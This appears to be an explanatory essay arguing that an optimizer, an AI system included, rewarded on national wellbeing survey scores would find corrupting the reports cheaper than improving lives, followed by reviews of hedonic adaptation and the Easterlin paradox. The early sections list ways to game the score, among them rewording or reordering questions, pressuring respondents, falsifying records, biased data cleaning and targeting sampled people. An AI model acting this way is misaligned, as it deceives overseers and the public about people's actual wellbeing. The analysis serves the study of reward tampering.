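# Why Corrupting Wellbeing Reports Is Cheaper for an Optimizer than Improving Lives

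## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Governments and researchers learn how well people's lives are going partly by asking them. In a survey, a few thousand people answer a short question with a number from 0 to 10, and the average is used as the country's score. By 2023, close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Over half used such measures in national wellbeing programmes, some of which inform budgets.

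When budgets depend on a wellbeing score, someone has a reason to raise it. They can do this by improving people's lives or by corrupting the reports people give about their lives. The argument is that corrupting the reports usually takes fewer resources, so anyone who tries hard enough to raise the score will drift towards doing that. This applies to ministries, companies and AI systems.

Suppose a government gives an AI system the single task of raising the country's average life satisfaction from 6.5 to 7.5. One point is a large change. Between 2006–2011 and 2020–2025, scores on a closely related scale fell by 0.81 points among people under 25 in North America, Australia and New Zealand. The Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) describes this as wellbeing having "dropped off a cliff". The system has to produce a rise larger than that fall across the whole country.

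### From a life to an index

The 6.5 is the mean answer to a survey question. In the wording that the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends, an interviewer asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The question is meant to capture a considered judgement of their life rather than their current mood. The OECD wants at least 2,000 respondents, and preferably 5,000 or more. The statistical office drops missing answers before taking the mean.

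The World Happiness Report, an annual international ranking, does much the same with a ladder question, which asks people to place their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible). Gallup, a polling company, contacts about 1,000 people a year in most countries, and the ranking is based only on their answers, pooled over three years. Our World in Data notes that Gallup weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population. If r is a recorded answer and w is its weight, the index is Σwr / Σw. People's lives affect the index only through r, and they affect r only indirectly.

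Suppose a survey respondent has been out of work for a year. His *life* includes the lost wage and mornings with nothing to do, which affect how he *feels* from day to day. When an interviewer calls, he forms a *judgement* of his life as a whole, which may or may not follow his feelings closely. He then gives an *answer*, which may be the number he has in mind or a slightly higher one, because he is talking to a stranger. The interviewer enters the answer as a *record*, and the statistical office combines 5,000 records into an *index*.

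Economists who work with these data know that a wellbeing report is different from wellbeing itself. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) defines the report as an answer to a survey question, and wellbeing as the quality of a person's life on some philosophical view of what makes a life good. It traces a good deal of confusion to the word "happiness", which people use for a feeling, for an answer about that feeling and for the thing they ultimately want. To get from answers to a statement about a nation, a researcher also has to assume that one person's wellbeing is comparable with another's, that everybody uses the numbers in the same way, that averaging them makes sense, and that the people who respond resemble those who don't. The last assumption is a strong one for the official British wellbeing survey, whose response rate was 17% in early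 2023.

An action at any link in the chain can raise the index, Σwr / Σw. If the man gets a job, the improvement passes through the whole chain. But the index also rises if a pill lifts his mood while he stays out of work, if a television campaign about how much worse things are abroad raises his judgement, or if a rumour that low scorers lose their benefits raises his answer. It rises too if someone at the office types 8 where he said 5, or reduces the weight on the unemployed.

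### Instrument, respondent and record

Report corruption means raising the score through such actions while lives stay as they were. It has three possible targets.

The instrument is everything the survey organisation settles before anyone answers: the wording, the scale, the order of the questions, telephone or web, and whom to ask. The OECD advises survey designers to put the life satisfaction question near the start, and never straight after questions about income, political beliefs or employment, because those questions may influence the answer. Someone who wants a higher number could use the same advice to work out which changes in question order might produce it.

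Corrupting the respondent means coaching, flattering, threatening or paying him until he gives a higher number for the same life. The record of his answers can also be corrupted after the interview, even through steps that resemble legitimate screening. Statistical offices screen for people who give the same extreme answer to every question, since they may not have been paying attention. A rule that removed people who answered all zeros but kept those who answered all tens would look like ordinary data cleaning, and it would raise the mean.

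Sampling makes corrupting the reports much easier. In a country of 50 million adults with a survey sample of 5,000, the system can raise the average by one point by adding a total of 5,000 points to the data file. To raise it honestly, the system would have to improve life for something like 50 million people, because nobody knows in advance who will be surveyed. If it could learn the names on the list, it might even send each of those people a large gift the week before. They really would be better off, and the index would rise, but nothing would change for the other 49,995,000. This still counts as corrupting the instrument, because the sample no longer represents the country.

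The boundary is less clear higher up the chain. If wellbeing is just feeling good, as hedonists hold, then the pill has improved the man's life and corrupted nothing. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, then whether the pill has improved his life depends on whether he wanted the pill or the job. The argument doesn't need these contested cases, because falsified records and rigged samples count as corruption on either view and are enough to cause the problem.

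### What Goodhart's law covers

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about monetary statistics that broke down after central banks adopted them as targets. In his own formulation, quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a statistical pattern is liable to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). Campbell's law, which is arguably older, fits wellbeing surveys even more closely. It holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator attracts "corruption pressures".

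Two quite different failures go under Goodhart's name, and they are easy to run together.

A score can weight the parts of a good life wrongly, and Benjamin and colleagues think single-question wellbeing indicators do. They argue that traditional indicators give too much weight to income and consumption, and that the single question seems to give them too little. Part of their evidence comes from asking people both what they would choose and which option would leave them happier. When one option offers more money and the other more sleep or a shorter commute, people choose the money more often than they predict it will make them happier. Medical students ranking the hospitals where they might train cared more about prestige, and about what suited their partner, than their own forecasts of wellbeing would imply. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues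 listed 136 aspects of wellbeing and asked about 4,600 Americans to make hypothetical choices between bundles of them. Happiness and life satisfaction counted for a lot, but aspects to do with family, security, values and freedom of choice counted for at least as much. The researchers concede that what people say they would choose is a biased guide to what they do choose, so the exact weights are uncertain, but the overall pattern is plausible.

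An optimizer trying to raise a misweighted score would do real good, but unevenly. The reported 7.5 would be accurate. People would be more satisfied with their lives, though perhaps poorer than they would have liked.

The other failure, which includes report corruption, is that the answers stop reflecting people's lives at all. A score of 7.5 is then no evidence of how anyone is doing. Better weights would fix a lopsided score, but not one that somebody is tampering with. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways to tamper with a metric in their catalogue of Goodhart effects. Someone can intervene on a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, or can set the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. Either way, the metric may rise, but it no longer depends on the goal. In a wellbeing survey, frightening a respondent is an example of the first, and recording a 5 as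 an 8 is an example of the second.

The damage also varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Falsifying a record is a weak case because it wastes some money but does not change people's lives, while a campaign of fear that raises the score is a strong case because it makes lives worse.

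### The four premises

An optimizer is any agent, human or artificial, that searches for the actions that most raise a given score. The word implies no malice. A branch manager hunting for better customer ratings is one. The argument about such an agent runs:

1. The optimizer's reward depends on the wellbeing report.
2. Lasting real improvement is expensive.
3. Report corruption is cheap.
4. The optimizer can reach the corrupting actions, and nothing else deters it.

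So the optimizer corrupts the report.

Improving lives and corrupting reports should be compared by marginal cost, which is the cost of raising the wellbeing score by one more unit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the next tenth of a point would cost 2 billion euros through better mental health care, but 20 million euros through rewording the survey and putting some pressure on respondents. An optimizer that maximizes only the score would choose the second option, regardless of what it spent on earlier gains. If some real improvements cost less than corruption, it will make those first, then turn to corruption once the next real improvement would cost more.

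A demand to raise reported wellbeing by a full point is more worrying than a demand for a twentieth of a point, because the optimizer may run out of easy ways to improve lives. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise say that Goodhart effects matter more when more optimizing power is behind the measure, and they expect AI to increase their importance. The two premises about effort also amount to one comparison, since corrupting the reports can be hard and still be the easier option if improving lives is harder.

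No single work states the whole argument for AI systems. Frey and Gallus (2013) come close for governments in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, where they say that a government can raise a national happiness index by improving conditions or by manipulating the index. For artificial agents, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain the incentive in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. The argument joins these claims by inferring that corrupting wellbeing reports takes less effort than improving lives, and that an optimizer would therefore prefer it.

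Contracts, bonus schemes and the objective functions of AI systems determine whether an optimizer's reward depends on the report. For AI, people are at least proposing that it should. *Positive AI* (2023) describes a growing movement of scholars who want wellbeing metrics inside AI systems so that the systems can optimize for them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, give a formula, R = αΠ + βF, in which Π is profit, engagement or output and F is a flourishing score. F combines self-rated life satisfaction and other survey answers with behavioural and administrative data, and its weight β grows towards 1 as advanced AI brings abundance. They add that their framework is not ready to run on its own as an AI reward function, and they want protection against Goodhart-type failures. But they also propose to judge projects by "Return on Flourishing", the change in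 F divided by the resources spent. Of two equal gains in F, the one that takes fewer resources scores higher, so if corrupted answers got into F, they would look like an excellent investment.

Testing the assumptions about access and deterrence requires evidence of what the optimizer can alter and what happens to it if someone notices. An independent statistical office, an audit, or an optimizer that cares about the people as well as the score might make the premise false. We can work out in theory which designs leave the incentive to corrupt reports in place, but to learn how often officials, firms or AI systems act on that incentive, we need cases in which they had the opportunity.

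The claim that corrupting wellbeing reports is cheap needs support from experiments that change people's answers without changing their lives, for instance by randomizing the order of the questions. The shift in answers has to be large enough to matter compared with a full point on the wellbeing scale, and someone has to estimate what it costs to produce. It also has to last until the next survey, or the optimizer has to pay for it again every year.

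Gains from real improvements can also fade, which is why the premise includes the word "lasting". If a pay rise lifts a woman's score from 6 to 7 this year and she is back at 6 by the next survey, the optimizer has gained one point for one year and must pay for another improvement. Testing the premise requires surveys that follow the same people for years after a windfall or an injury, national records covering decades of economic growth, and trials that compare the points gained with the money spent.

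## Why do gains in life satisfaction tend to fade?

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of an event's effect on wellbeing over time. In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called it a hedonic treadmill, on which people run after happiness and stay where they are. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) point out in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that, if the theory is right, every policy meant to raise a population's wellbeing will fail, because people adapt to whatever it changes. In that case, no amount of spending could produce a lasting real improvement, and an optimizer could keep a score up only by corrupting the reports.

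The evidence doesn't support anything that strong. Some effects are gone within two years, while others are still there after seven.

### Attention, aspirations and comparisons

One explanation, discussed in the 2006 review *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* by Diener, Lucas and Scollon, is that a circumstance affects people for as long as it holds their attention. New things hold it for a while, and so do events that people can't explain to themselves. Suppose a family moves out of a flat with a leaking roof. For the first few months, they notice the dry ceiling every time it rains. A year later they have stopped thinking about it, so it doesn't come to mind when an interviewer asks about their life as a whole. At the time of the review, nobody had tested the theory rigorously, which would mean repeatedly asking people what they were attending to.

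In a field experiment in the slums of El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, researchers gave randomly chosen families prefabricated houses to replace shelters made of cardboard and tin. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a draft textbook chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, the families' satisfaction with their housing rose substantially and stayed up. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that entire gain disappeared within about 28 months, even though they still rated the houses highly when asked. The chapter's explanation is that people who judge their life as a whole think first of relationships, work and health, and pay little attention to a sound house. The experiment gives this explanation some indirect support.

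This is a problem for anyone whose reward depends on the broad question, because the house continues to keep out the rain but raises the score for only about two years.

Rising aspirations work differently, because people still notice what they have but want more. If life satisfaction is a judgement of how close people's lives are to the lives they want, it stays flat when both rise together. The Replication Index chapter gives the example of a phone bought in 2026 that will seem outdated in 2028, even though it works as well as ever. The chapter predicts that aspirations matter most where people compare themselves with others, as they do with income.

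Brickman and Campbell thought that people judge their circumstances against their own past, other parts of their life and what other people have. A woman may be pleased with her salary because it is higher than last year's, or displeased because her colleagues earn more.

The comparison with the past is the easiest to write down. Luhmann and Intelisano give a version by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein from 1999:

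AL_t = aX_{t−1} + (1 − a)AL_{t−1}

X is what the person has, AL is the adaptation level (the level that feels neutral), and a is the speed of adaptation, from 0 to 1. At 0 the neutral level never moves, and at 1 it is simply whatever the person had last time. How good things feel depends on the gap between the two:

u_t = c + f(X_t − AL_t)

Suppose a woman has earned 2,000 euros a month for years and now gets 2,400, and let a be 0.5. In the first year, her pay is 400 euros above what feels normal to her. By the next year, the pay that feels normal has risen to 2,200 euros, so the gap is 200. It then shrinks to 100 and later to 50. If a gap of 800 euros adds one point to her life satisfaction, her score is 0.5 points above its level before the raise in the first year, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, even though she still earns 2,400 euros.

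The constant c stands for whatever is good or bad regardless of what came before. Frederick and Loewenstein included it because they thought some things, such as a new romance, feel good no matter how many a person has had. An event with a large c keeps much of its effect for as long as the circumstance lasts. So the formula allows for complete fading or hardly any, and researchers have to follow people through actual events to find out which applies.

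### Twenty-two lottery winners

In the 1978 study that made adaptation famous, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls, but didn't follow any of them over time. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than both other groups, but their average was above the midpoint of the scale, which was higher than the researchers thought people might expect.

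Later accounts exaggerated the result. According to the Replication Index chapter, Ed Diener wrote in an influential 1984 review that quadriplegics were no less happy than anyone else. In 2006, Diener, Lucas and Scollon reexamined the original figures and found that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, a gap that most psychologists would call large.

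The result for the winners is also weak because the sample was small. With 22 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) reports a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for German men on the 0 to 10 scale. With that spread, a prize would have to raise life satisfaction by about 1.5 points for so small a study to detect it reliably.

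Also, no one knew how happy the winners and the accident victims had been beforehand. Clark and colleagues point out that outgoing people may do more of the activities that cause spinal injuries. If so, the victims may have started out happier than the controls, and the comparison would understate how much happiness they lost.

Larger lottery studies have since found gains. In *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, Oswald and Winkelmann used German panel data and found that winning raised people's satisfaction with their income. According to Newser's *Winning the Lottery Is No Curse*, the 342 winners each won at least $2,770, and their satisfaction with life also rose, especially after big wins. In Britain, Gardner and Oswald's *Money and Mental Wellbeing* compared people who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 with people who had won little or nothing. Two years later, the winners' mental wellbeing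 had improved by 1.4 points on the GHQ, a psychological distress questionnaire. The GHQ doesn't measure life satisfaction, and a gain seen at two years might not last ten, but under the treadmill theory it should have been shrinking fast by then.

### Twins and the set point

In the other founding study, published in 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen used data on twins to estimate how much of the difference between people's wellbeing is inherited. They put the figure at 80% for the stable component, the part that persists from one measurement to the next. A person's score was also easier to predict from their twin's score than from their own social and economic circumstances. Lykken and Tellegen concluded that circumstances hardly matter and introduced the term "set point" for the level to which a person is said to return.

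The 80% figure applies only to the stable part of the variance in life satisfaction, which is 52% of the total in a meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite. Eighty percent of 52% is about 42%, close to the 30 to 40% that twin studies find on average for wellbeing as a whole. That leaves more than half of the variation to other things, including measurement error.

Even if the figure were 80% for everything, that wouldn't mean people's wellbeing is fixed. Heritability is the share of the *differences* between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. If a government raised everyone's wellbeing by exactly one point, those differences wouldn't change, so heritability would still be 80%.

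Heritability also depends on how varied people's circumstances are. Among people who live similarly, circumstances explain less of the variation in wellbeing, so genes explain a larger share. A study of comfortable people in one country may therefore find high heritability but reveal little about what would happen if their circumstances changed a lot. Even identical twins differ in wellbeing, which is one reason some researchers prefer to think of the set point as a range.

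People's scores drift over time. When researchers measure the same people twice, the correlation between the two scores falls as the interval grows, and for wellbeing it levels off at about 0.30, compared with 0.60 for personality. In one German sample that Diener and colleagues describe, 24% of people's scores changed significantly between the first five years of a 17-year period and the last five, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more. Most people's scores stayed roughly the same, though that could be because their lives changed little.

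### Following the same people for years

To tell whether people's life satisfaction is stable because they adapt or because little has happened to them, researchers need to track them before and after an event. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked the same people about their life satisfaction every year since 1984. Clark and colleagues used its first twenty waves, with over 130,000 yearly observations of men and women, to study six life events. They compared each person with the same person in other years, so that they wouldn't mistake cheerful people being more likely to marry for an effect of marriage. Their estimates, in points on the 0 to 10 scale, are as follows.

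| Event | First year (men / women) | After 2–3 years (men / women) | After 5 years or more (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, for those still out of work | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |
| Marriage, for those still married | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Divorce | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Widowhood | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
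| Birth of a child | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
| Layoff | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |

Marriage is the textbook case of a gain that fades. For both sexes the boost has gone by the third year. Unemployment among men is the textbook case of a loss that doesn't, and the table understates it, because the unemployment figures compare people with those outside the labour force, such as students and homemakers. Men with jobs score another 0.23 points above that group, so a man who goes from work to unemployment loses about one full point. After five years he is still about three quarters of a point down. (That last figure comes from only 70 yearly observations, and the one for women from 33, so neither is precise.)

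The contrast between unemployment and layoff is also helpful. A layoff is an event, and many of the people in that row soon had another job, while the people in the top row were still unemployed.

Researchers disagree about whether unemployment keeps life satisfaction lower after people return to work. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, a 15-year study of more than 24,000 Germans, people who found new jobs did not fully regain their former satisfaction, and earlier unemployment did not make a second spell any easier. The Replication Index chapter argues that this lasting effect failed to replicate in studies with better controls, and that whatever remains probably reflects lower income. The disagreement matters less here because both sides accept that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and rises when they find a job.

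Sources disagree about how quickly life satisfaction recovers after widowhood. Clark and colleagues find that it initially drops by a full point, but that most of this loss is gone after two years. Diener and colleagues, citing earlier work on the same German panel, say that recovery took about eight years and was not quite complete. The methods differ, and Clark and colleagues had data on only 123 widowers and 377 widows, so recovery time can only be estimated roughly, at somewhere between two and eight years.

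The effect of marriage is more complicated than the table suggests. Men in the German panel were already 0.32 points more satisfied in the year before their wedding, presumably because they had already found their future partner. A study that measures the gain only from the wedding onward will therefore miss much of it. Among couples who had moved in together first, satisfaction rose with cohabitation, rose again around the wedding, and then fell back to the level of cohabitation, which was still above the level of single life.

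The Replication Index chapter makes the same case with its own figures from the panel. People who had a partner throughout 2008 to 2016 averaged 7.27, and those who had none in that period averaged 6.70. People who were single in 2008 but had a partner by 2012 and still had one in 2016 averaged 7.30. People who find partners may differ in other ways from those who don't, so some of that half point may not be due to the partner, but the difference doesn't appear to wear off after two years.

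Severe disability also has a lasting effect. Diener and colleagues report on a study by Lucas that followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years on either side of the onset. People certified as fully disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than before, which would be roughly two points on the German scale, and they recovered very little. The Replication Index chapter cautions that many of these people were old and in declining health, and somebody whose condition keeps getting worse has no stable situation to adapt to. A young person who loses a leg and gets good rehabilitation might recover much more.

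People's feelings can recover sooner than their judgements of their lives. In one early study that Diener and colleagues cite, people with new spinal injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight kinds of event. Most of the events had stronger and more consistent effects on people's judgements of their lives than on their feelings. Wellbeing indices mostly rely on these judgements, so they should detect lasting harms that a question about yesterday's mood might miss.

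### Which effects last

Luhmann and colleagues also found that an event's supposed desirability did not explain its effects. However, *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which bereavement, divorce and unemployment led to sustained declines, while marriage and childbirth brought temporary gains.

On present evidence, the effects of weddings, births, and layoffs followed by a new job fade, as do those of better housing, at least on the broad question. Long unemployment and severe disability have lasting effects. Having a partner and receiving a large sum of money probably do too, though the studies above don't settle how many years the effect of the money lasts. The effect of widowhood fades slowly. Divorce is hard to place, because Clark and colleagues find people better off after five years, whereas Diener and colleagues count it among the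 events with long-lasting effects. The last years of a failing marriage are often miserable, so the measured effect of divorce depends heavily on which years count as "before".

Average changes in life satisfaction obscure large differences between people. In the German data on marriage, people who reacted most positively to their wedding tended to remain above their earlier level many years later, while others ended up below theirs. Changes in satisfaction varied almost as much from person to person as initial satisfaction did.

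Life events often come in clusters, such as losing a job, divorcing and moving house within two years, which makes it hard to tell which event caused which change. *Life Events and Life Satisfaction* (Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effects of several events together, using 41,402 events in the lives of 40,121 Germans. The gains from new relationships, cohabitation and marriage began before the event, peaked around it and shrank over the following years, according to PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*. So the fading of these gains is not just an artefact of studying events one at a time. Some of it may reflect a change in what people mean by a given score, a problem that also comes up with national income.

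People are poor at predicting how much they will adapt to changes in their lives. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared the life satisfaction people predicted shortly after an event with what they reported five years later. People who had just married, been widowed, become unemployed or become disabled made systematic errors, at least partly because they did not foresee how far they would adapt. A government that asks citizens what would make them more satisfied, and then provides it, may produce less lasting satisfaction than expected.

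### What fading does to the price

Suppose a programme raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.5 points. If the gain lasts for ten years, it produces 5 point-years, where a point-year is one extra point for one person for one year. If the gain halves every year, as the gain from the woman's pay rise did, the ten-year total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or about 1 point-year. The programme costs the same either way, so each point-year costs about five times as much when the gain fades.

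An optimizer that has to keep a person's score half a point above its old level must replace the quarter point that disappears each year. Over ten years, it must add 0.5 points at the start and 0.25 points nine more times, for a total of 2.75 points. If the gain lasted, the first 0.5 points would be enough.

So adaptation supports premise 2, the claim that lasting real improvement is expensive, for many of the things governments might pay for, but not for all of them. A job for a man who would otherwise stay unemployed is worth close to a point of life satisfaction in every year he would have been out of work. Preventing a severe disability may be worth two points a year for as long as the person lives. These gains may still be expensive to produce for reasons other than fading.

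Opportunities for lasting improvements are limited. If 5% of adults are unemployed and each would gain a full point from a job, finding work for all of them would raise the national average by 0.05 points. A government that wants to raise the average from 6.5 to 7.5 would still need another 0.95 points. An optimizer that starts with lasting improvements will eventually have to rely more on those that fade, so each further tenth of a point will take more resources.

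All this assumes that the score counts year after year. If the reward depends on a single survey, a gain that lasts until the interview raises it as much as one that lasts for life. Adaptation then hardly affects how hard it is to raise the score by improving lives, but it does change which improvements are worth making, because a lasting gain from a job counts no more than an equal but temporary gain from a wedding.

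Gains from corrupting answers can also fade through adaptation. If somebody cheers up a respondent with a small present before the interview, the good mood will pass. Richard Solomon and John Corbit's 1974 opponent-process theory even predicts a short dip below the starting level once the pleasant thing stops. The mood has to last only until the respondent answers, but somebody has to produce it again for the next survey. A falsified record does not fade, so a 5 that a clerk enters as an 8 is still an 8 ten years later. The clerk would have to falsify next year's answers as well, but a biased rule for cleaning the data, once in place, would raise the average every year without further effort.

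## Does making a whole country richer raise reported satisfaction?

Unlike one person's pay rise, economic growth raises most people's pay together, and it can go on for decades. If growth also raised life satisfaction, a government could use ordinary economic policy to move its country's average from 6.5 to 7.5. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin compared national income with survey answers and found reason to doubt that growth has this effect.

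### The paradox, then and now

At any one time, people with higher incomes report more happiness than people with lower ones, and reported happiness is higher in richer countries than in poorer ones. But over the long run, happiness doesn't grow significantly faster in countries where income grows faster. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) defines the paradox this way. "Happiness" in this literature means a judgement of one's life as a whole, so it covers both life satisfaction and the ladder question.

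Easterlin's original evidence on how happiness changed over time covered only the United States, from 1946 to 1970. Americans' happiness rose for some years and then fell back, which he described as "a noticeable swing, but little indication of any net trend up or down" (quoted in O'Connor 2026, *The Easterlin Paradox*).

The later test uses many more countries. Easterlin and O'Connor fit a straight line to each country's happiness scores over time and check whether the lines are steeper in countries with faster average growth in GDP per head over the same years. They use 54 countries from the World and European Values Surveys, covering 28 years on average, and 96 from the Gallup World Poll, covering about 14 years. In both datasets, happiness rose slightly faster in countries with faster growth, but neither link was statistically significant. Taken at face value, an extra percentage point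 of growth every year would take 1,000 years to raise happiness by one point on the first estimate, and 500 years on the second.

O'Connor notes that most countries in the data became happier, but the gains didn't track economic growth. In China, GDP per head rose rapidly in the 1990s while happiness fell, which Easterlin and O'Connor attribute to rising unemployment and a weakening safety net. Happiness began to rise once the government acted on both.

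### Comparison and aspiration

The standard explanation is that people judge their income against other people's. A simple formula shows how this could produce the paradox:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(own income) − c × ln(other people's income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. If one person's income doubles, her satisfaction rises by b × ln 2. If everybody's income doubles, it rises by only (b − c) × ln 2, or not at all if c is as large as b. The rich are still happier than the poor in every survey, because their incomes are still higher. Easterlin and O'Connor accept that a big lottery win makes the winner happier, but think nobody would be happier if everyone won.

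In *Does Relative Income Matter?*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009) find from American surveys going back to 1972 that people on a given income are less happy when those they compare themselves with earn more. They think this helps explain why happiness has stayed flat for decades in the United States and Germany.

The other standard explanation is that the rise in aspirations described in the previous section happens across a whole population as it gets richer.

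The comparison account doesn't easily explain why happiness drops in recessions, since nobody falls behind if everyone's income falls together. Easterlin and O'Connor argue that people in a recession compare their income with their own earlier peak, because they took on mortgages and other debts when they could afford them. This is a plausible addition to the account, and other researchers have found that happiness responds more to downturns than to expansions.

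Comparison with neighbours also does not easily explain why rich countries are happier, since most people's neighbours live in the same country. Easterlin proposed that the countries that industrialized early also adopted social policies earlier. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per head was under $4,000 in 2011 prices. On this view, the same countries became richer and happier first, without the one causing the other.

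### The challenge from Stevenson and Wolfers

In *Economic Growth and Subjective Wellbeing* (2008), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reject the paradox. They find that happiness rises with income across countries at about the same rate as it does across people within a country, and they find no level of wealth beyond which the gains stop. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison account, because if people mostly cared about being ahead of their compatriots, income differences between countries should matter much less than differences within them. Stevenson and Wolfers also find that happiness rises as a country's economy grows.

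Stevenson and Wolfers also dispute some of the classic cases. Japan's satisfaction scores look flat from 1958 to 1987 despite rapid economic growth, but the survey questions changed during that period. Within the stretches that used the same question, they find that satisfaction rose with GDP.

In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin (2016) replies that his critics confuse business cycles with long-run trends. Everyone agrees that happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards. A survey series that starts at the bottom of a slump and ends at the top of a boom will therefore show income and happiness rising together, even if neither has any lasting effect on happiness. According to Easterlin and O'Connor, Stevenson, Wolfers and Daniel Sacks later cut the European series into ten-year pieces and left out an available wave of the World Values Survey that would have lengthened the other series.

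The point about cycles is sound, but it doesn't address Japan, where the series is long and the problem is the survey's wording. Easterlin and O'Connor's own result also depends on which data they include. A significant positive link appears when they accept Gallup series of ten years instead of twelve, and also when they add the former communist countries whose surveys began only after their economies had collapsed. They have a good reason to exclude these countries, whose data cover a recovery and not a full cycle. Still, a finding of "no significant link" that depends on such choices is a weak basis for policy.

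Researchers still disagreed in 2026. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) find that income raises happiness in low-income countries, both between countries and over time. In rich countries, income has no significant effect once they account for social variables such as health and social support, and in middle-income countries the results are mixed. O'Connor thinks yearly data like this mostly reflect short-run movements. He points to Nigeria, where GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell.

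The two sides, then, disagree outright about poor countries but are closer on rich ones, though the social variables complicate the comparison. If growth pays for hospitals that make people healthier, a statistical model that holds health constant leaves out part of growth's effect on satisfaction.

### How much satisfaction would growth buy?

Most estimates of the effect of income use a logarithmic model:

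satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

The effect of a given sum shrinks as people get richer, but each doubling adds the same amount, b × ln 2, or about 0.69b. In the 2024 version of their paper, using Gallup data from over 150 countries, Oparina and colleagues put b at 0.4 across individuals. A panel of West Germans from the 1980s gives 0.25 for changes in household income from one year to the next, according to Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*

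With a coefficient of 0.3, which lies between the two, doubling income adds 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21 points, to reported satisfaction. Income has to grow by a factor of e^(1/0.3), which is about 28, to add a full point. At 2% growth a year, that takes 168 years.

Easterlin and O'Connor's results can also be converted to values of b, the change in reported satisfaction per unit of ln(income). One extra percentage point of growth adds about 0.01 to ln(income) each year, so a satisfaction gain of one point in 1,000 years corresponds to a b of 0.1, and a gain of one point in 500 years to a b of 0.2.

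| Estimate | b | Points from doubling income | Growth in income needed for one point | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor, long-run trends, Values Surveys | 0.1 | 0.07 | 22,000-fold | 505 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, long-run trends, Gallup | 0.2 | 0.14 | 148-fold | 252 |
| Prati and Senik, yearly changes, West Germany | 0.25 | 0.17 | 55-fold | 202 |
| Worked example | 0.3 | 0.21 | 28-fold | 168 |
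| Oparina and colleagues, across individuals | 0.4 | 0.28 | 12-fold | 126 |
| Oparina and colleagues, across countries, no social variables | 0.6 | 0.42 | 5-fold | 84 |

(The Values Surveys use a scale from 1 to 10, so the top row isn't exactly comparable with the others.)

The two sides' estimates are closer than their rhetoric suggests. A b of 0.2 from a supporter of the paradox is close to a b of 0.25 from people's yearly incomes. The most generous estimate in Easterlin and O'Connor, for the former communist countries, implies that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take 100 years to raise satisfaction by one point. O'Connor cites that figure to show how weak the link is, but it corresponds to a b of 1, which is higher than any in the table. A century of that extra growth makes a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so nobody should expect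 a large gain in satisfaction from it.

The size of b also helps to explain why the dispute has lasted so long. If b is 0.3, a country that grows by 3% a year should gain about a sixth of a point more over 28 years than one that grows by 1%. Survey noise can easily hide a difference that small. In the American data that Prati and Senik assemble, the average ladder score jumped from 6.67 in 2005 to 7.18 in 2006, when the data switched from one Gallup survey to another.

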